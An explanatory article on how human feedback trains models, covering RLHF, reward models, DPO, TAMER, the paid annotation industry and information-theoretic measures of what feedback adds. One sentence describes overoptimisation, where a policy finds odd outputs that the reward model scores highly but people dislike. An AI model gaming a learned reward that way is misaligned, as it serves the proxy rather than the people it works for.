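# Human feedback as a source of knowledge for learning systems

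## How human judgements enter a trained model

In machine learning, human feedback is any judgement, correction, comparison or comment by a person that developers use to change a model. A radiologist who outlines a tumour on a scan gives feedback, and so does a contractor who reads two summaries of a news story and picks the better one. The major chatbots have had this kind of training in addition to much longer training on plain text. Researchers worked out the techniques on video games and simulated robots before they turned to language.

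### Labels and losses

A model is a function that turns an input into an output using adjustable numbers called parameters. A training program sets the parameters using examples, called the training data. In the simplest case, each example has a label, which is a person's answer to a question about it. For instance, an annotator (anyone who gives labels or other feedback) labels an email "spam" or "not spam", and the model takes the same email as input and outputs a probability that it is spam. A formula called the loss measures how far that probability is from the label. The training program adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this over all the examples, often many times.

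The usual loss here is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's answer. If the annotator labelled an email "spam", the loss is 0.11 if the model had put 90% on spam and 2.30, more than twenty times as much, if it had put 10% on spam. Whatever the annotator knew about the email affects the model only through that number. The loss does not record the annotator's reasons, and a careless label affects the parameters exactly as much as the same label chosen carefully.

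A base language model is trained without annotators. It learns only to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection, and the text itself supplies the right answer. This gives the model wide knowledge but no particular standards. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A good model should know about the misconception but should not assert it in half of its answers. Similarly, a coding assistant needs to recognise common bugs but should write like the few programmers who avoid them. The prediction loss cannot draw this distinction, because it falls whenever the model matches the text as people wrote it. People therefore have to indicate which of the behaviours the model has learned it should use.

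### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

In reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives a score for how well it did, and shifts towards the actions that scored highly. In a video game, this can be the game's score. For most uses of language, nobody can write down a formula for the score, so reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits one to people's judgements. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a good example, the procedure OpenAI used to turn its base model GPT-3 into the instruction-following InstructGPT.

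First, about 40 contractors wrote demonstrations, which are good answers to prompts. Some of the roughly 13,000 prompts came from OpenAI's customers, and the contractors wrote the others. The training program then adjusted GPT-3 to predict the contractors' answers, using the same loss as in pretraining.

Writing a good answer takes time, and people can often judge two answers more easily than they can write one. The next stage therefore collects comparisons, also called preferences, in which a person chooses the better of two outputs. The model from the first stage produces several answers to the same prompt, and an annotator ranks them. Ouyang and colleagues showed their contractors between four and nine answers at a time, over about 33,000 prompts. Ranking four answers gives six comparisons, and ranking nine gives 36. Because each answer appears in several comparisons, the reward model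 overfitted in a single pass through the data when the team shuffled them all together as separate examples. Processing all the comparisons from one prompt together prevented this.

The comparisons train a reward model, which gives any output a score. Its makers take the language model from the first stage and replace its last layer, the one that predicts words, with a layer that produces a single number. To connect scores with choices they need an assumption about how people choose, and the common one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

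P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers, and P(A over B) is the chance that a person prefers A. This chance depends only on the difference between the scores. Equal scores give 50%. If A scores one point more than B, the formula gives 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or 73%; a lead of two points gives 88%, and three gives 95%. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) notes that chess ratings work on the same principle, since the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

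The reward model is then trained like any other model on labelled data. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the annotator's actual choice. With A one point ahead, the loss is 0.31 for a vote for A and 1.31 for a vote for B, and training adjusts the scores to reduce it. If a hundred people judged this pair and 73 chose A, the loss would be lowest with A almost exactly one point ahead. The gap between two scores therefore reflects how reliably people choose one answer over the other, not how much better that answer is, so a small flaw that everybody notices produces a large gap.

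The formula also does not determine the zero point of the scale. Adding ten points to the score of every answer to a given prompt does not change the formula's predictions, and Rafailov and colleagues prove that it does not change the best policy either. Comparisons within prompts therefore cannot by themselves establish whether a good answer to one question is better than a good answer to another. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero by convention, shifting the scores so that the contractors' own demonstrations averaged zero.

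The last stage trains the language model, now called the policy because it is treated as a rule for choosing outputs. The policy receives a prompt and writes an answer, and the reward model scores it. A reinforcement learning algorithm, usually proximal policy optimization (PPO), then makes high-scoring answers more likely. Ouyang and colleagues ran this stage on about 31,000 prompts and needed no human labels, because the reward model replaces the annotators and can score as many answers as the computers can produce.

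The danger is that the reward model learned from a limited set of answers. If the policy wanders far from them, it may find odd outputs that score well and that no person would like, a failure with the name overoptimisation. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model:

score that counts = r(answer) − β × log(probability under the policy / probability under the starting model)

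The constant β sets the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.1 and the policy has become twenty times as likely as the starting model to give a certain answer, the penalty is 0.1 × log 20, or about 0.3 points. The shift is worthwhile only if the answer scores at least that much higher than its rivals. Rafailov and colleagues note that the penalty also preserves variety, because without it the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

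The best policy under this trade-off takes the starting model's probability for each answer, multiplies it by exp(r/β), and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. A one-point lead in r multiplies an answer's odds against its rival by 2.7 when β is 1, and by about 22,000 when β is 0.1. The developer sets β, without any say from the annotators, and so decides how much weight a modest majority of them should have against everything the model learned from text.

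Developers can repeat the process by collecting new comparisons of the improved policy's answers and fitting a new reward model. For InstructGPT, though, most of the comparisons were of answers from models fine-tuned only on demonstrations.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, rearranges the formula for the best policy to calculate an answer's score from the policy itself. The score is β times the logarithm of the answer's current probability divided by its probability at the start of training. DPO puts these implied scores into the Bradley–Terry formula and adjusts the policy until they predict the annotators' choices, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

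### Feedback among other forms of knowledge

People have many ways of giving a learning system knowledge that its data lack. *Informed Machine Learning*, a survey by von Rueden, Mayer and colleagues (2019, last revised 2021), classifies a large number of them. The survey defines knowledge as "validated information about relations between entities in certain contexts". It calls machine learning informed when a system learns from both data and prior knowledge, provided that the knowledge comes from an independent source, has a formal representation, and enters the training explicitly.

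The clearest cases come from physics. Water in a lake does not get less dense with depth, so a programmer training a model to predict lake temperatures can add a term to the loss that grows whenever the predictions imply that it does. The term needs no labels, since the programmer can check predictions against the rule for any input.

Von Rueden and colleagues found eight such representations in the literature. For each, they identified the usual source of the knowledge, where it usually enters training, and the main reason for using it.

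| Representation | Example | Usual source | Usual point of entry | Main aims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebraic equations | Nothing moves faster than light | Science | Learning algorithm | Less data, agreement with known laws |
| Differential equations | The heat equation | Science | Learning algorithm | Agreement with known laws, less data |
| Simulation results | Artificial traffic scenes | Science | Training data | Less data |
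| Spatial invariances | A rotated object keeps its class | General knowledge | Model structure | Performance |
| Logic rules | If it flies and lays eggs, it is a bird | General knowledge | Model structure | Performance |
| Knowledge graphs | "Man wears shirt" | General knowledge | Model structure | Performance, less data |
| Probabilistic relations | A driver's age bears on aversion to risk | Experts | Model structure | Less data |
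| Human feedback | Brush strokes that correct an object's outline | Experts | Learning algorithm | Less data, performance, interpretability |

Human feedback is the least formal entry. It comes mainly from the intuition that experts such as engineers and physicists build up over years and cannot easily write out, but can pass on without explaining their decisions. It is also the only entry with interpretability among its main aims, reflecting work in which users correct a model's explanations as well as its answers, for instance when it classified an image correctly but for the wrong reason. According to the survey, though, interpretability was still a minor goal across the whole field.

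The category fits a little awkwardly in the scheme because the source is not fully independent of the learner. A law of physics exists before anyone trains a model, whereas a comparison between two chatbot answers exists only because the model produced those answers. By a related standard, the scheme leaves out ordinary active learning, in which the learner picks the examples for people to label. The word "expert" can also mislead. OpenAI screened its contractors for their ability to spot harmful outputs and their sensitivity to the preferences of different groups, not for professional knowledge. Christiano and colleagues gave their contractors a task description of one or two sentences. These people contributed intuition, but of a kind that most adults have.

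The survey's account of the practical difficulties still holds up. It lists the delay while a system waits for a person, the difficulty of formalizing intuition, and the cost of evaluation with human judges. It identifies a learned estimate of reward as a promising remedy, since the estimate can give unlimited feedback on cases that no person has judged. RLHF applies this remedy to language.

### From TAMER to language models

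The idea of modelling the judge goes back at least to TAMER ("Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement"), a framework from the University of Texas at Austin described in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009). A person watches a program act and signals approval or disapproval by pressing a button or saying "good" or "bad". The program predicts these signals, corrects its prediction after each one, and then takes the action for which it expects the most approval. It doesn't learn from silence, because the trainer may have looked away, or may have been satisfied and left.

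TAMER does not use the game's score, so it avoids a hard problem in reinforcement learning. When a reward arrives only at the end of a game, an ordinary learner has to work out which of its many moves deserved the credit. A human trainer has already thought about where a move will lead, so the program can treat the trainer's signal as a judgement of the last few moves, much like a label. Knox and Stone (2008) report in *TAMER* that their Tetris program cleared more than 50 lines on average by its third game and learned about ten times faster than the best programs that taught themselves. They also suspected that trainers raise their standards as the program improves, so that the same play would be rated lower later in training, but they had not tested this.

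Giving a running commentary takes constant attention, which no trainer could sustain for tasks that need thousands of hours of play. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues replaced it with occasional comparisons of video clips one or two seconds long. *Deep TAMER* (2017) applied the older approach to large neural networks. Nine people each spent 15 minutes training a program to play a bowling video game, and all nine programs matched or beat their trainers' average scores. The test was small, with one game and a human average from only two rounds each, but it is an example of people teaching a skill beyond their own level. Ziegler and colleagues in 2019 and Stiennon and colleagues in 2020 later used comparisons to train language models to continue a text in a given style or summarise it. Ouyang and colleagues then extended the method to the full mix of requests that customers were sending to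 GPT-3.

### Who gives feedback in 2026

InstructGPT relied on 40 contractors, and supplying people for this kind of work is now an industry. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) reports that brokers such as Mercor, Surge and Outlier recruit programmers, lawyers, bankers and journalists for AI developers, at rates that can exceed $150 an hour. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters were advertising that rate for attorneys in October. These rates are at the top of the market. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), reprinted from The New York Times, reports that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors a total of more than $4 million a day, or roughly $130 each. Two years earlier, the journalist Eliza Partika told Nieman Lab that most Outlier projects paid between $17 and $20 an hour.

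The work has changed along with the pay. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) ("Their new job is to teach AI to replace them"), the Chinese version of a report by The Verge and New York Magazine, includes an account by a contractor under the pseudonym Katya, who had lost a career in content marketing to automation. On Katya's first project, several hundred people made up questions that a user might ask a chatbot. For each question they wrote an ideal answer, and then a rubric, which is a detailed list of the criteria that made the answer ideal. One task took hours, and other workers reviewed the result. A rubric holds far more of a professional's knowledge than a vote for answer A over answer B. A lawyer's rubric for a memo might require that it name the governing statute and give the right filing deadline, which someone outside the profession would not know to look for.

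The report traces the demand for rubrics to the success of AI in programming. A computer can check whether code compiles and prints what it should, so a model can practise by trial and error without an annotator. There is no such test for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so AI companies have paid professionals billions of dollars to write criteria for judging such work.

Ordinary users are another source of judgements. Chatbots commonly invite them to rate an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which costs the developer almost nothing and reflects what people really ask. But users choose when to rate and follow no instructions, so developers also pay people to grade conversations afterwards. Partika reviewed real, anonymised chats from products such as ChatGPT and Meta AI and scored the model's replies against a rubric. Katya's second project similarly involved grading how well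 a chatbot had followed instructions and whether its tone was right, in conversations with users who often seemed to be in Malaysia or Vietnam and practising their English.

A growing share of the training signal comes from machines. Rafailov and colleagues described in 2023 how developers had language models produce the preference data for qualities such as harmlessness, with people contributing only a written rubric. An AI judge scores each output against the rubric, so a single page of human writing can guide millions of scores. Automatic checks rely even less on human judgement, since a test that runs the code doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the answer. People still decide what the test should check, but they do so before the model has produced any output.

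## What it means for feedback to add information

Developers pay for votes, grades and rubrics because they expect them to add something the model's existing data lack. Information theory makes this expectation precise. Feedback adds information about a target, such as whether a tumour is malignant, if someone who has studied all the data could, on average, predict the target better with the feedback than without it.

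With D for the data, T for the target and F for the feedback, the amount added is the conditional mutual information:

I(F; T | D) = H(T | D) − H(T | D, F)

H is the entropy, or average remaining uncertainty, in bits. For a yes-or-no question where "yes" has probability p, the entropy is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

A yes-or-no question has one bit of uncertainty when the odds are even, 0.47 bits when one answer is 90% likely, and none when the answer is certain. Suppose a scan leaves the odds of malignancy even, and a biopsy report then makes one answer or the other 90% likely. The report has added 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits of information. A particular report may leave a fairly confident doctor less sure than before, but the average information gained over all possible reports is never negative for someone who weighs them correctly. Training programs usually treat labels as correct,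 so they lack this guarantee, and bad labels can make a model worse.

The definition does not require the person to be more accurate than the model. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) shows this with the medical records of 3,617 emergency patients with gastrointestinal bleeding. Hospitals have a standard risk score for these patients, based on nine characteristics such as pulse and haemoglobin. Judged by what later happened to the patients, the doctors' decisions to admit or discharge were right 55% of the time. A rule that admitted everyone with a score above seven was right 79% of the time, but it would have sent home about a quarter of the patients who needed care, while the doctors sent home about 1% of them.

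The team then paired patients who were identical on all nine characteristics and checked what would happen if the two patients in each pair swapped decisions. If the doctors had no information beyond the nine characteristics, swaps should improve accuracy about as often as they reduce it. Among 1,000 pairs, 42 swaps would have made the decisions less accurate and two more accurate. The doctors evidently had further information. For instance, they could ask whether a patient was taking blood thinners, which the score doesn't include.

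This tests whether I(F; T | D) is above zero, where D is the nine characteristics. A positive result does not guarantee a practical gain. A follow-up, *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024), found that the doctors' judgement did not reduce the mean squared error of predictions over the whole patient population. The test's result also applies only to these nine characteristics. If a hospital also recorded whether patients took blood thinners, its doctors might add less information.

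### Facts and wishes

The target can be a fact about the world, such as a diagnosis, or a fact about what people want, such as how long a reply to a customer should be. A large text corpus may contain enough information to determine one but not the other. For example, a model trained on it may be able to identify remedies that doctors reject, but not whether a user wants a doctor's advice or a convincing quack character for a Victorian novel.

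The corpus already contains much about what people want, in complaints, reviews and etiquette guides, so feedback usually narrows down which of several familiar standards applies to a particular product or request.

People's wishes are an awkward target because the same people give the feedback. If whatever an annotator chose counted as what they wanted, no choice could be mistaken. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) avoids this by defining the target as a "deliberative reward", the evaluation a person would give after taking in everything relevant. By this definition, an annotator who picks a fluent answer without noticing its error has made a mistake about their own preferences.

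In *The Alignment Bottleneck*, Cao (2025) describes two stages between what people want and the feedback they give. People first form a judgement, and then they express it. The feedback cannot carry more information about what they want than either stage passes on. Someone who wants correct tax advice may miss a wrong threshold, so their judgement doesn't reflect it. Or they may notice it but have only a thumbs-down button, which can't identify the error.

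### The boundary between feedback and training data

The informed machine learning survey by von Rueden and colleagues excludes ordinary active learning because the human knowledge there serves "for label generation only", but it includes comparisons of video clips and TAMER's signals of approval. This boundary looks odd because a comparison is also a label, attached to a pair of outputs instead of a single input.

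There is a reasonable case for separating labels from outside knowledge. A law of physics constrains the model's predictions for every input, whereas a label directly concerns only one. The survey treats labelling as part of preparing the data, which people do as the project requires. If labels counted as outside knowledge, almost every supervised model would be "informed" and the term would distinguish very little. The separation is useful to an engineer who wants to know how to build a differential equation into a neural network.

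The survey's criterion concerns how knowledge enters the system, and the same knowledge can enter in several ways. A pathologist might mark a hundred slides as cancerous, or write down the rule that separates them from the rest. The rule is more compact and covers more cases, but the labels and the rule come from the same expertise, and both can reduce uncertainty about the next slide. The survey also counts expert demonstrations, which can enter as training data.

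For the question of what people add, the information definition is the better guide. It makes the line between feedback and data a matter of bookkeeping. A label is feedback when it arrives and becomes part of D afterwards, when the next label has to add something further:

I(F₁, F₂; T | D) = I(F₁; T | D) + I(F₂; T | D, F₁)

An exact repeat of an earlier label therefore adds no information. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) similarly argue in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* that a whole preference dataset should be worth less for building a reward model if the underlying language model has already been trained on it with RLHF.

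### Five test cases

The most favourable case is a pathologist labelling an image of a rare disease. If D contains few or no examples of the disease, the label reduces uncertainty about this patient and about later patients whose images share the features that identify the disease. The pathologist may know something that the image does not show, such as the patient's history, or the image may contain everything needed but the model may have had too few examples to learn how to read it.

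*Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) gives a method for detecting when an expert adds information, whether from extra facts or from a better reading of the same data. The method sorts cases into groups within which no model of a chosen type can usefully predict the outcome, then checks whether the expert's predictions still correlate with the outcome. Suppose half the patients in such a group are ill, and the doctor calls half of them ill and is right 70% of the time. Using the doctor's answer cuts the mean squared error from 0.25 to 0.21, an improvement that no model of the chosen type can match. On chest X-rays of patients who might have a collapsed lung, the algorithms were better on average, but human judgement could improve the predictions for nearly 30% of patients, whom the method identifies in advance. The method does not by itself establish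 whether the doctors had extra facts or were better at reading the image.

A choice between two true answers of different lengths adds little or no information about the world. If the annotator picks the shorter one, the learner gains information about what people want, but one choice does not show whether the annotator valued brevity, the layout or a particular phrase. The choice may also come from a habit the annotator would reject on reflection. Xing points out that a consistent preference for concise answers or familiar formats fits the Bradley–Terry model perfectly, so a good fit does not show that the scores measure quality.

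Under this definition, a label that an ideal learner could have inferred from D adds no information, even if it helps a weaker learner. Suppose a staircase lamp is lit when exactly one of its two switches is up. If D contains the wiring rule and the positions of the switches, a person who labels each record "lit" or "unlit" adds zero bits. But a model that can only assign a separate weight to each switch and add them up cannot represent the rule. If all four combinations of positions are equally common, the best this model can do is predict a 50% chance that the lamp is lit every time, so for this model each label removes a full bit of uncertainty.

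Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, changed the definition to deal with such learners. They begin with a set V of the predictors that a learner is able to use. The uncertainty H_V is the lowest average loss that any predictor in V can reach, using the usual logarithmic loss. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes the conditional form, which for feedback is

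I_V(F → T | D) = H_V(T | D) − H_V(T | D, F)

If V contains every possible predictor, this is the ordinary conditional mutual information. With a smaller V, the two can differ greatly. Xu and colleagues give the example of intercepted messages in code. A reader with unlimited computing power could work out the enemy's plans from them, but a realistic reader learns almost nothing until somebody decrypts them. Decryption therefore creates usable information without any new observation. Calculation cannot, however, increase ordinary information, a limit called the data processing inequality.

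Much human feedback is like decryption in that it makes information usable to a model that already has it. A lawyer who labels a contract clause "unenforceable" may rely only on the contract and the statutes, all of which may be in D, but the label still supplies a conclusion that the model could not reach. The value of a label therefore depends on the learner, and a stronger model that can work out the answer gains nothing from it. A stronger model can also gain more from feedback, since a written explanation is useful only to a model that can read it. Shen and colleagues trained reward models on pairs of clearly dissimilar answers, which they expected to be more informative than random pairs. These pairs often helped a model with 350 million parameters but made little difference to models with a billion or more.

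Usable information is also easier to measure than ordinary mutual information, which is hard to estimate for images or text. A researcher can train two models of the same type, one with the feedback and one without, and compare their losses on new cases. Xu and colleagues prove that such estimates become reliable with enough data, as long as the model family V is not too complex.

The more recent *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure that has no target. This measure, epiplexity, is the amount of structure that a learner with limited computation can extract from data, excluding content that the learner can never predict. A file of random passwords has high entropy, but its epiplexity would be near zero. One of the paper's examples is AlphaZero, a program that became superhuman at board games using only the rules and practice against itself. Because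 the rules are short, classical theory wrongly implies that it learned almost nothing. But epiplexity does not measure whether the structure is useful for a given task, so it cannot replace a definition that has a target when the question is what an annotator contributed.

A judge who flips a coin adds nothing under either definition. The vote has one bit of entropy, the most a yes-or-no answer can have, but all of it is about the coin. Feedback can therefore be unpredictable without being informative. Random votes can also do harm, because a reward model that treats them as real preferences will score the two answers equally, even if one is better.

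An annotator who copies the model's answer adds nothing either, because the model could already produce it. But copying looks much like checking. Suppose a model is right on 90% of yes-or-no questions. An annotator who corrects every mistake adds 0.47 bits per question on average, because each unchanged answer is now certain instead of 90% likely. An annotator who approves everything adds zero bits, yet the two give the same label on nine questions out of ten. If the annotator pastes in a different model's answer, the label may add information, but that information comes from the other model's training.

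### How much one judgement carries

A choice between two answers can carry at most one bit of information, and it carries a full bit only if both choices were equally likely beforehand. If the learner could already predict the choice with 90% confidence, the limit is 0.47 bits. *STRIDE* (2026) states the general rule that the information in a reward cannot exceed the reward's entropy.

Human judges make mistakes, which lowers the figure further. Their accuracy is hard to observe directly, but developers can measure how often two judges agree. Shen and colleagues cite 73% for the InstructGPT project. Assume that one answer in each pair really is better, that it is equally likely to be either one, and that every judge has the same chance p of picking it, independently of the others. Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong:

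p² + (1 − p)² = 0.73

p = (1 + √(2 × 0.73 − 1)) / 2 = (1 + √0.46) / 2 ≈ 0.84

The equation has a second solution, p ≈ 0.16, because judges who are usually wrong agree as often as judges who are usually right. Agreement rates cannot rule this out, so the calculation must also assume that judges do better than chance. An error rate of 16% leaves 0.64 bits of uncertainty about which answer is better, so a judgement carries 1 − 0.64 = 0.36 bits. The same steps give the figures for other rates of agreement.

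| Two judges agree | Each is right | Information per judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0 bits |
| 60% | 72% | 0.15 bits |
| 73% | 84% | 0.36 bits |
| 80% | 89% | 0.49 bits |
| 90% | 95% | 0.70 bits |
| 100% | 100% | 1 bit |

A second judge of the same pair adds only about 0.2 bits, less than the first, bringing the total to about 0.57. Still, information from repeated votes on the same question accumulates. Cao derives a minimum error that extra training labels cannot remove, but it applies when every new case has its own target and the learner sees that target only through one limited piece of feedback.

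The assumption of equal error rates is the easiest to fault. If 46% of pairs were so clear that every judge got them right, and judges effectively guessed at random on the other 54%, two judges would still agree 73% of the time, since 0.46 + 0.54 × 0.5 = 0.73. Each judge would then be right on 73% of pairs, not 84%. A learner would get an average of 0.46 bits per judgement if it could identify the clear pairs, and 0.16 if it could not. The same agreement rate can therefore correspond to very different amounts of information.

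The assumption that judges err independently is also doubtful, and shared mistakes make feedback look more informative than it is. If every judge picks the longer answer, for example, they all agree and the formula gives a full bit, but their votes add no information about quality beyond what a word count would give. In other cases, neither answer is better, and two judges disagree because they want different things. The calculation treats this disagreement as error, although it is information about people.

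Xing identifies another problem, which is that votes can split evenly for different reasons. Judges may be divided over two poems because they are equally good ("hard because close"), or over two answers about a drug because nobody checked the doses and one is wrong by a factor of ten ("hard because hidden"). The Bradley–Terry model assigns nearly equal scores in both cases, even though the dosing error could be fatal.

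Xing's model multiplies the true difference in quality by an attention factor, β, before it affects the vote. With full attention (β = 1), an answer that is one point better wins 73% of votes, as in the ordinary formula. With β at 0.1, it wins 52.5%. When attention is low, the information in each vote shrinks with the square of β. Identifying the better answer with at most a 5% chance of error takes at least four votes with β at 1 and at least 325 with β at 0.1. Even with unlimited votes, a developer can learn only the product of attention and the quality difference. Separating the two requires other evidence, such as a judgement from someone who had time to check the dose.

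Xing also looked for signs of the problem in Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two chatbots. If each chatbot has a single underlying score, A's lead over C should equal A's lead over B plus B's lead over C. In 15,001 votes covering 32 chatbots, 4.2% of the pattern of leads did not add up this way, against an average of 2.5% expected from chance (p = 0.008). Using a single score lost only roughly 0.001 bits of information per comparison after correction for sampling noise. This is weak evidence about attention in either direction, because mixing votes from different people and prompts can also keep leads from adding up, and judges who are equally inattentive to everything would produce leads that add up perfectly.

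A reward model can be good even when each label carries few bits, because it pools thousands of labels. Shen and colleagues reversed 30% of the labels in four preference datasets. For judges who are 84% accurate, that would cut the information per label from 0.36 bits to about 0.05. The reward models still kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy, mainly because they became less confident without changing which answer they preferred. However, guessing already gets half of all pairs right, so keeping 79% may leave a model only slightly better than chance. If its best accuracy was 70%, for example, 79% of that is only 55%.

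### Comparisons, corrections and demonstrations

*Feedback Descent* (2025) observes that a comparison discards why one output is better and how to improve the other, although annotators could easily supply brief reasons. Suppose that a model writes ten sentences about a treaty and gets the date wrong in one of them. A rejection shows only that something is wrong. If the error was equally likely to be in any sentence, identifying the one with the error adds log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits. If the true date was equally likely to be any of 30 years, supplying it adds another 4.9 bits. A correction of a few words therefore carries 8.2 bits, about as much as 23 comparisons at 0.36 bits each, even if no comparison repeated information from another.

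A demonstration can carry even more information. If a model gave each word of an expert's 100-word answer a probability of one half, the answer would provide 100 bits of information, though many of them would concern incidental wording rather than what makes the answer good. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes written comments as richer than a score and cheaper to collect than a complete demonstration.

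The bit counts are upper limits on what a model could learn. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, estimates that a pass-or-fail result on a long task may supply less than one bit per million words or word fragments the model generates, and warns that this figure is such a limit. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) starts from the puzzle that reinforcement learning keeps succeeding with so few bits. A bit about which behaviour to use may change a model's usefulness more than a thousand bits about the phrasing of a web page.

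Training can also fail to make full use of rich feedback. Song and colleagues had an automated judge write critiques of a model's answers and let the model try again. Ordinary reinforcement learning on both attempts improved the second attempt but barely changed the first, so the model had learned to use critiques but not to answer much better without them. The first attempt improved substantially only when the team trained the model to produce the corrected answer on its first try, or to predict the critique.

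One advantage of a comparison over a demonstration is that a developer can design it to isolate a single question. If an expert's model answer is short, formal and free of jokes, the learner cannot know which of these qualities the expert intended. A choice between two answers that differ only in their jokes directly tests which is preferred in that respect, and provides at most one bit of information.

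## How comparisons, corrections and other feedback are read as evidence

Someone who wants a household robot to keep off a rug can demonstrate the right path, choose between two recorded paths, push the robot aside, switch it off, or tell it to avoid the rug. All of these carry information about the same wish, but a learning program needs a common scale to combine them. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) proposed one method for every kind of feedback. The program treats the person's action as a choice from a set of options and works out which wishes would have made that choice likely.

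### The choice rule

A reward function r represents the person's wishes by giving a score to every possible behaviour of the robot. A behaviour here is a whole sequence of movements, such as one path across a room.

The set of options, C, contains everything the person could have chosen. For a comparison, the options are the two clips on the screen. For a demonstration, they are all the behaviours the person could have shown, although nobody lists them.

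A grounding function, ψ, maps each option to a behaviour. This is necessary because r scores only behaviours, and some options, such as a push or a sentence, are not behaviours. In comparisons and demonstrations, each option is already a behaviour, so ψ leaves it unchanged.

The probability that the person picks option c is then

P(c | r) = exp(β × r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β × r(ψ(c′)))

where the sum runs over every option c′ in C. The constant β measures the person's reliability, and has nothing to do with the penalty constant of the same name in RLHF. If β is zero, the person picks at random. As β grows, they pick the best option more and more consistently. With two options and β at 1, the rule is the Bradley–Terry formula.

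Jeon and colleagues derive the exponential form from a weak assumption. Suppose a researcher knows only how far, on average, a person's choices fall short of the best available reward. Of the probability distributions that fit this average, the exponential one has the highest entropy, so it assumes the least beyond what the researcher knows. Each average shortfall corresponds to exactly one value of β, and a larger shortfall means a smaller β.

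After seeing the choice, the learner updates its beliefs about the reward function with Bayes' rule:

P(r | c) = P(c | r) × P(r) / P(c)

P(r) is the probability the learner gave to r before seeing the choice, and P(c) is the probability of the choice averaged over all the reward functions the learner considers possible.

### An example with four behaviours

Suppose the robot can cross the room in four ways, A, B, C and D. One of them has reward 2 for the owner and the others have reward 0. The learner initially assigns each way a 25% probability of being the good one, and β is 1.

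The owner demonstrates A. If A is the good one, the chance of this demonstration was e² / (e² + 3), or 71%. If any other behaviour is the good one, the chance was 1 / (e² + 3), or 9.6%. Bayes' rule gives

P(A is good) = (0.25 × 0.711) / (0.25 × 0.711 + 3 × 0.25 × 0.096) ≈ 0.71

Suppose the owner instead watches clips of A and B and prefers A. If A is good, the chance of this is e² / (e² + 1), or 88%. If B is good, the chance is 12%. If C or D is good, the owner has no reason to prefer either clip, so the chance is 50%.

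P(A is good) = (0.25 × 0.881) / (0.25 × (0.881 + 0.119 + 0.5 + 0.5)) ≈ 0.44

| Probability of being the good behaviour | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any feedback | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| After a demonstration of A | 71.1% | 9.6% | 9.6% | 9.6% |
| After preferring A to B | 44.0% | 6.0% | 25% | 25% |
| After both | 85.3% | 1.6% | 6.6% | 6.6% |

The comparison provides no evidence about C or D, but the demonstration is evidence against both, because the owner could have shown either one and did not. For the last row, the learner multiplies the probabilities of the two choices under each hypothesis, which is correct only if the choices are independent given the reward function.

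### Pushes, switches and sentences

With other kinds of feedback, it takes more thought to identify the options the person was choosing from and what each one stands for. Jeon and colleagues work through most of the kinds in use at the time, including these.

| Feedback | Options | Behaviour each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Physical correction | Every push the person could have given | The planned path, bent to pass through the new position |
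| Off switch | Switching off, or leaving the robot alone | Standing still from then on, or finishing the plan |
| Instruction | Every instruction the person might have given | Any behaviour that fits the instruction, all equally likely |
| Praise or punishment | Praise, or punishment | What the robot did, or what the person expected it to do |
| State of a room | Every state the room could be in | The past actions that would have left it that way |

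A push moves the robot at one moment, while the reward function scores the whole path. The grounding function therefore keeps the start and end of the path fixed and spreads the change smoothly over the points between. In an example with a rug, a correction gave information about the rug but not the destination, because every path a correction could produce still ended there. A demonstration gave information about both, because some of the alternative paths never reached the destination.

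This rule treats switching a robot off as a comparison between stopping now and carrying on. Suppose that stopping is worth 0 to the owner, and that the learner thinks the rest of its plan is equally likely to be worth 2 or −2. With β at 1, the owner would press the switch 12% of the time if the plan were worth 2 and 88% of the time if it were worth −2. A press therefore raises the probability that the plan was bad from 50% to 88%, and leaving the robot running lowers it to 12%. TAMER, by contrast, learned nothing when the trainer gave no feedback.

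To interpret praise and punishment, Jeon and colleagues draw on experiments in which people judged a program against what they expected of it. Knox and Stone had suspected that the people training their Tetris program did the same. A program that treats punishment as a fixed low score would misinterpret a trainer who punishes it only because they now expect better.

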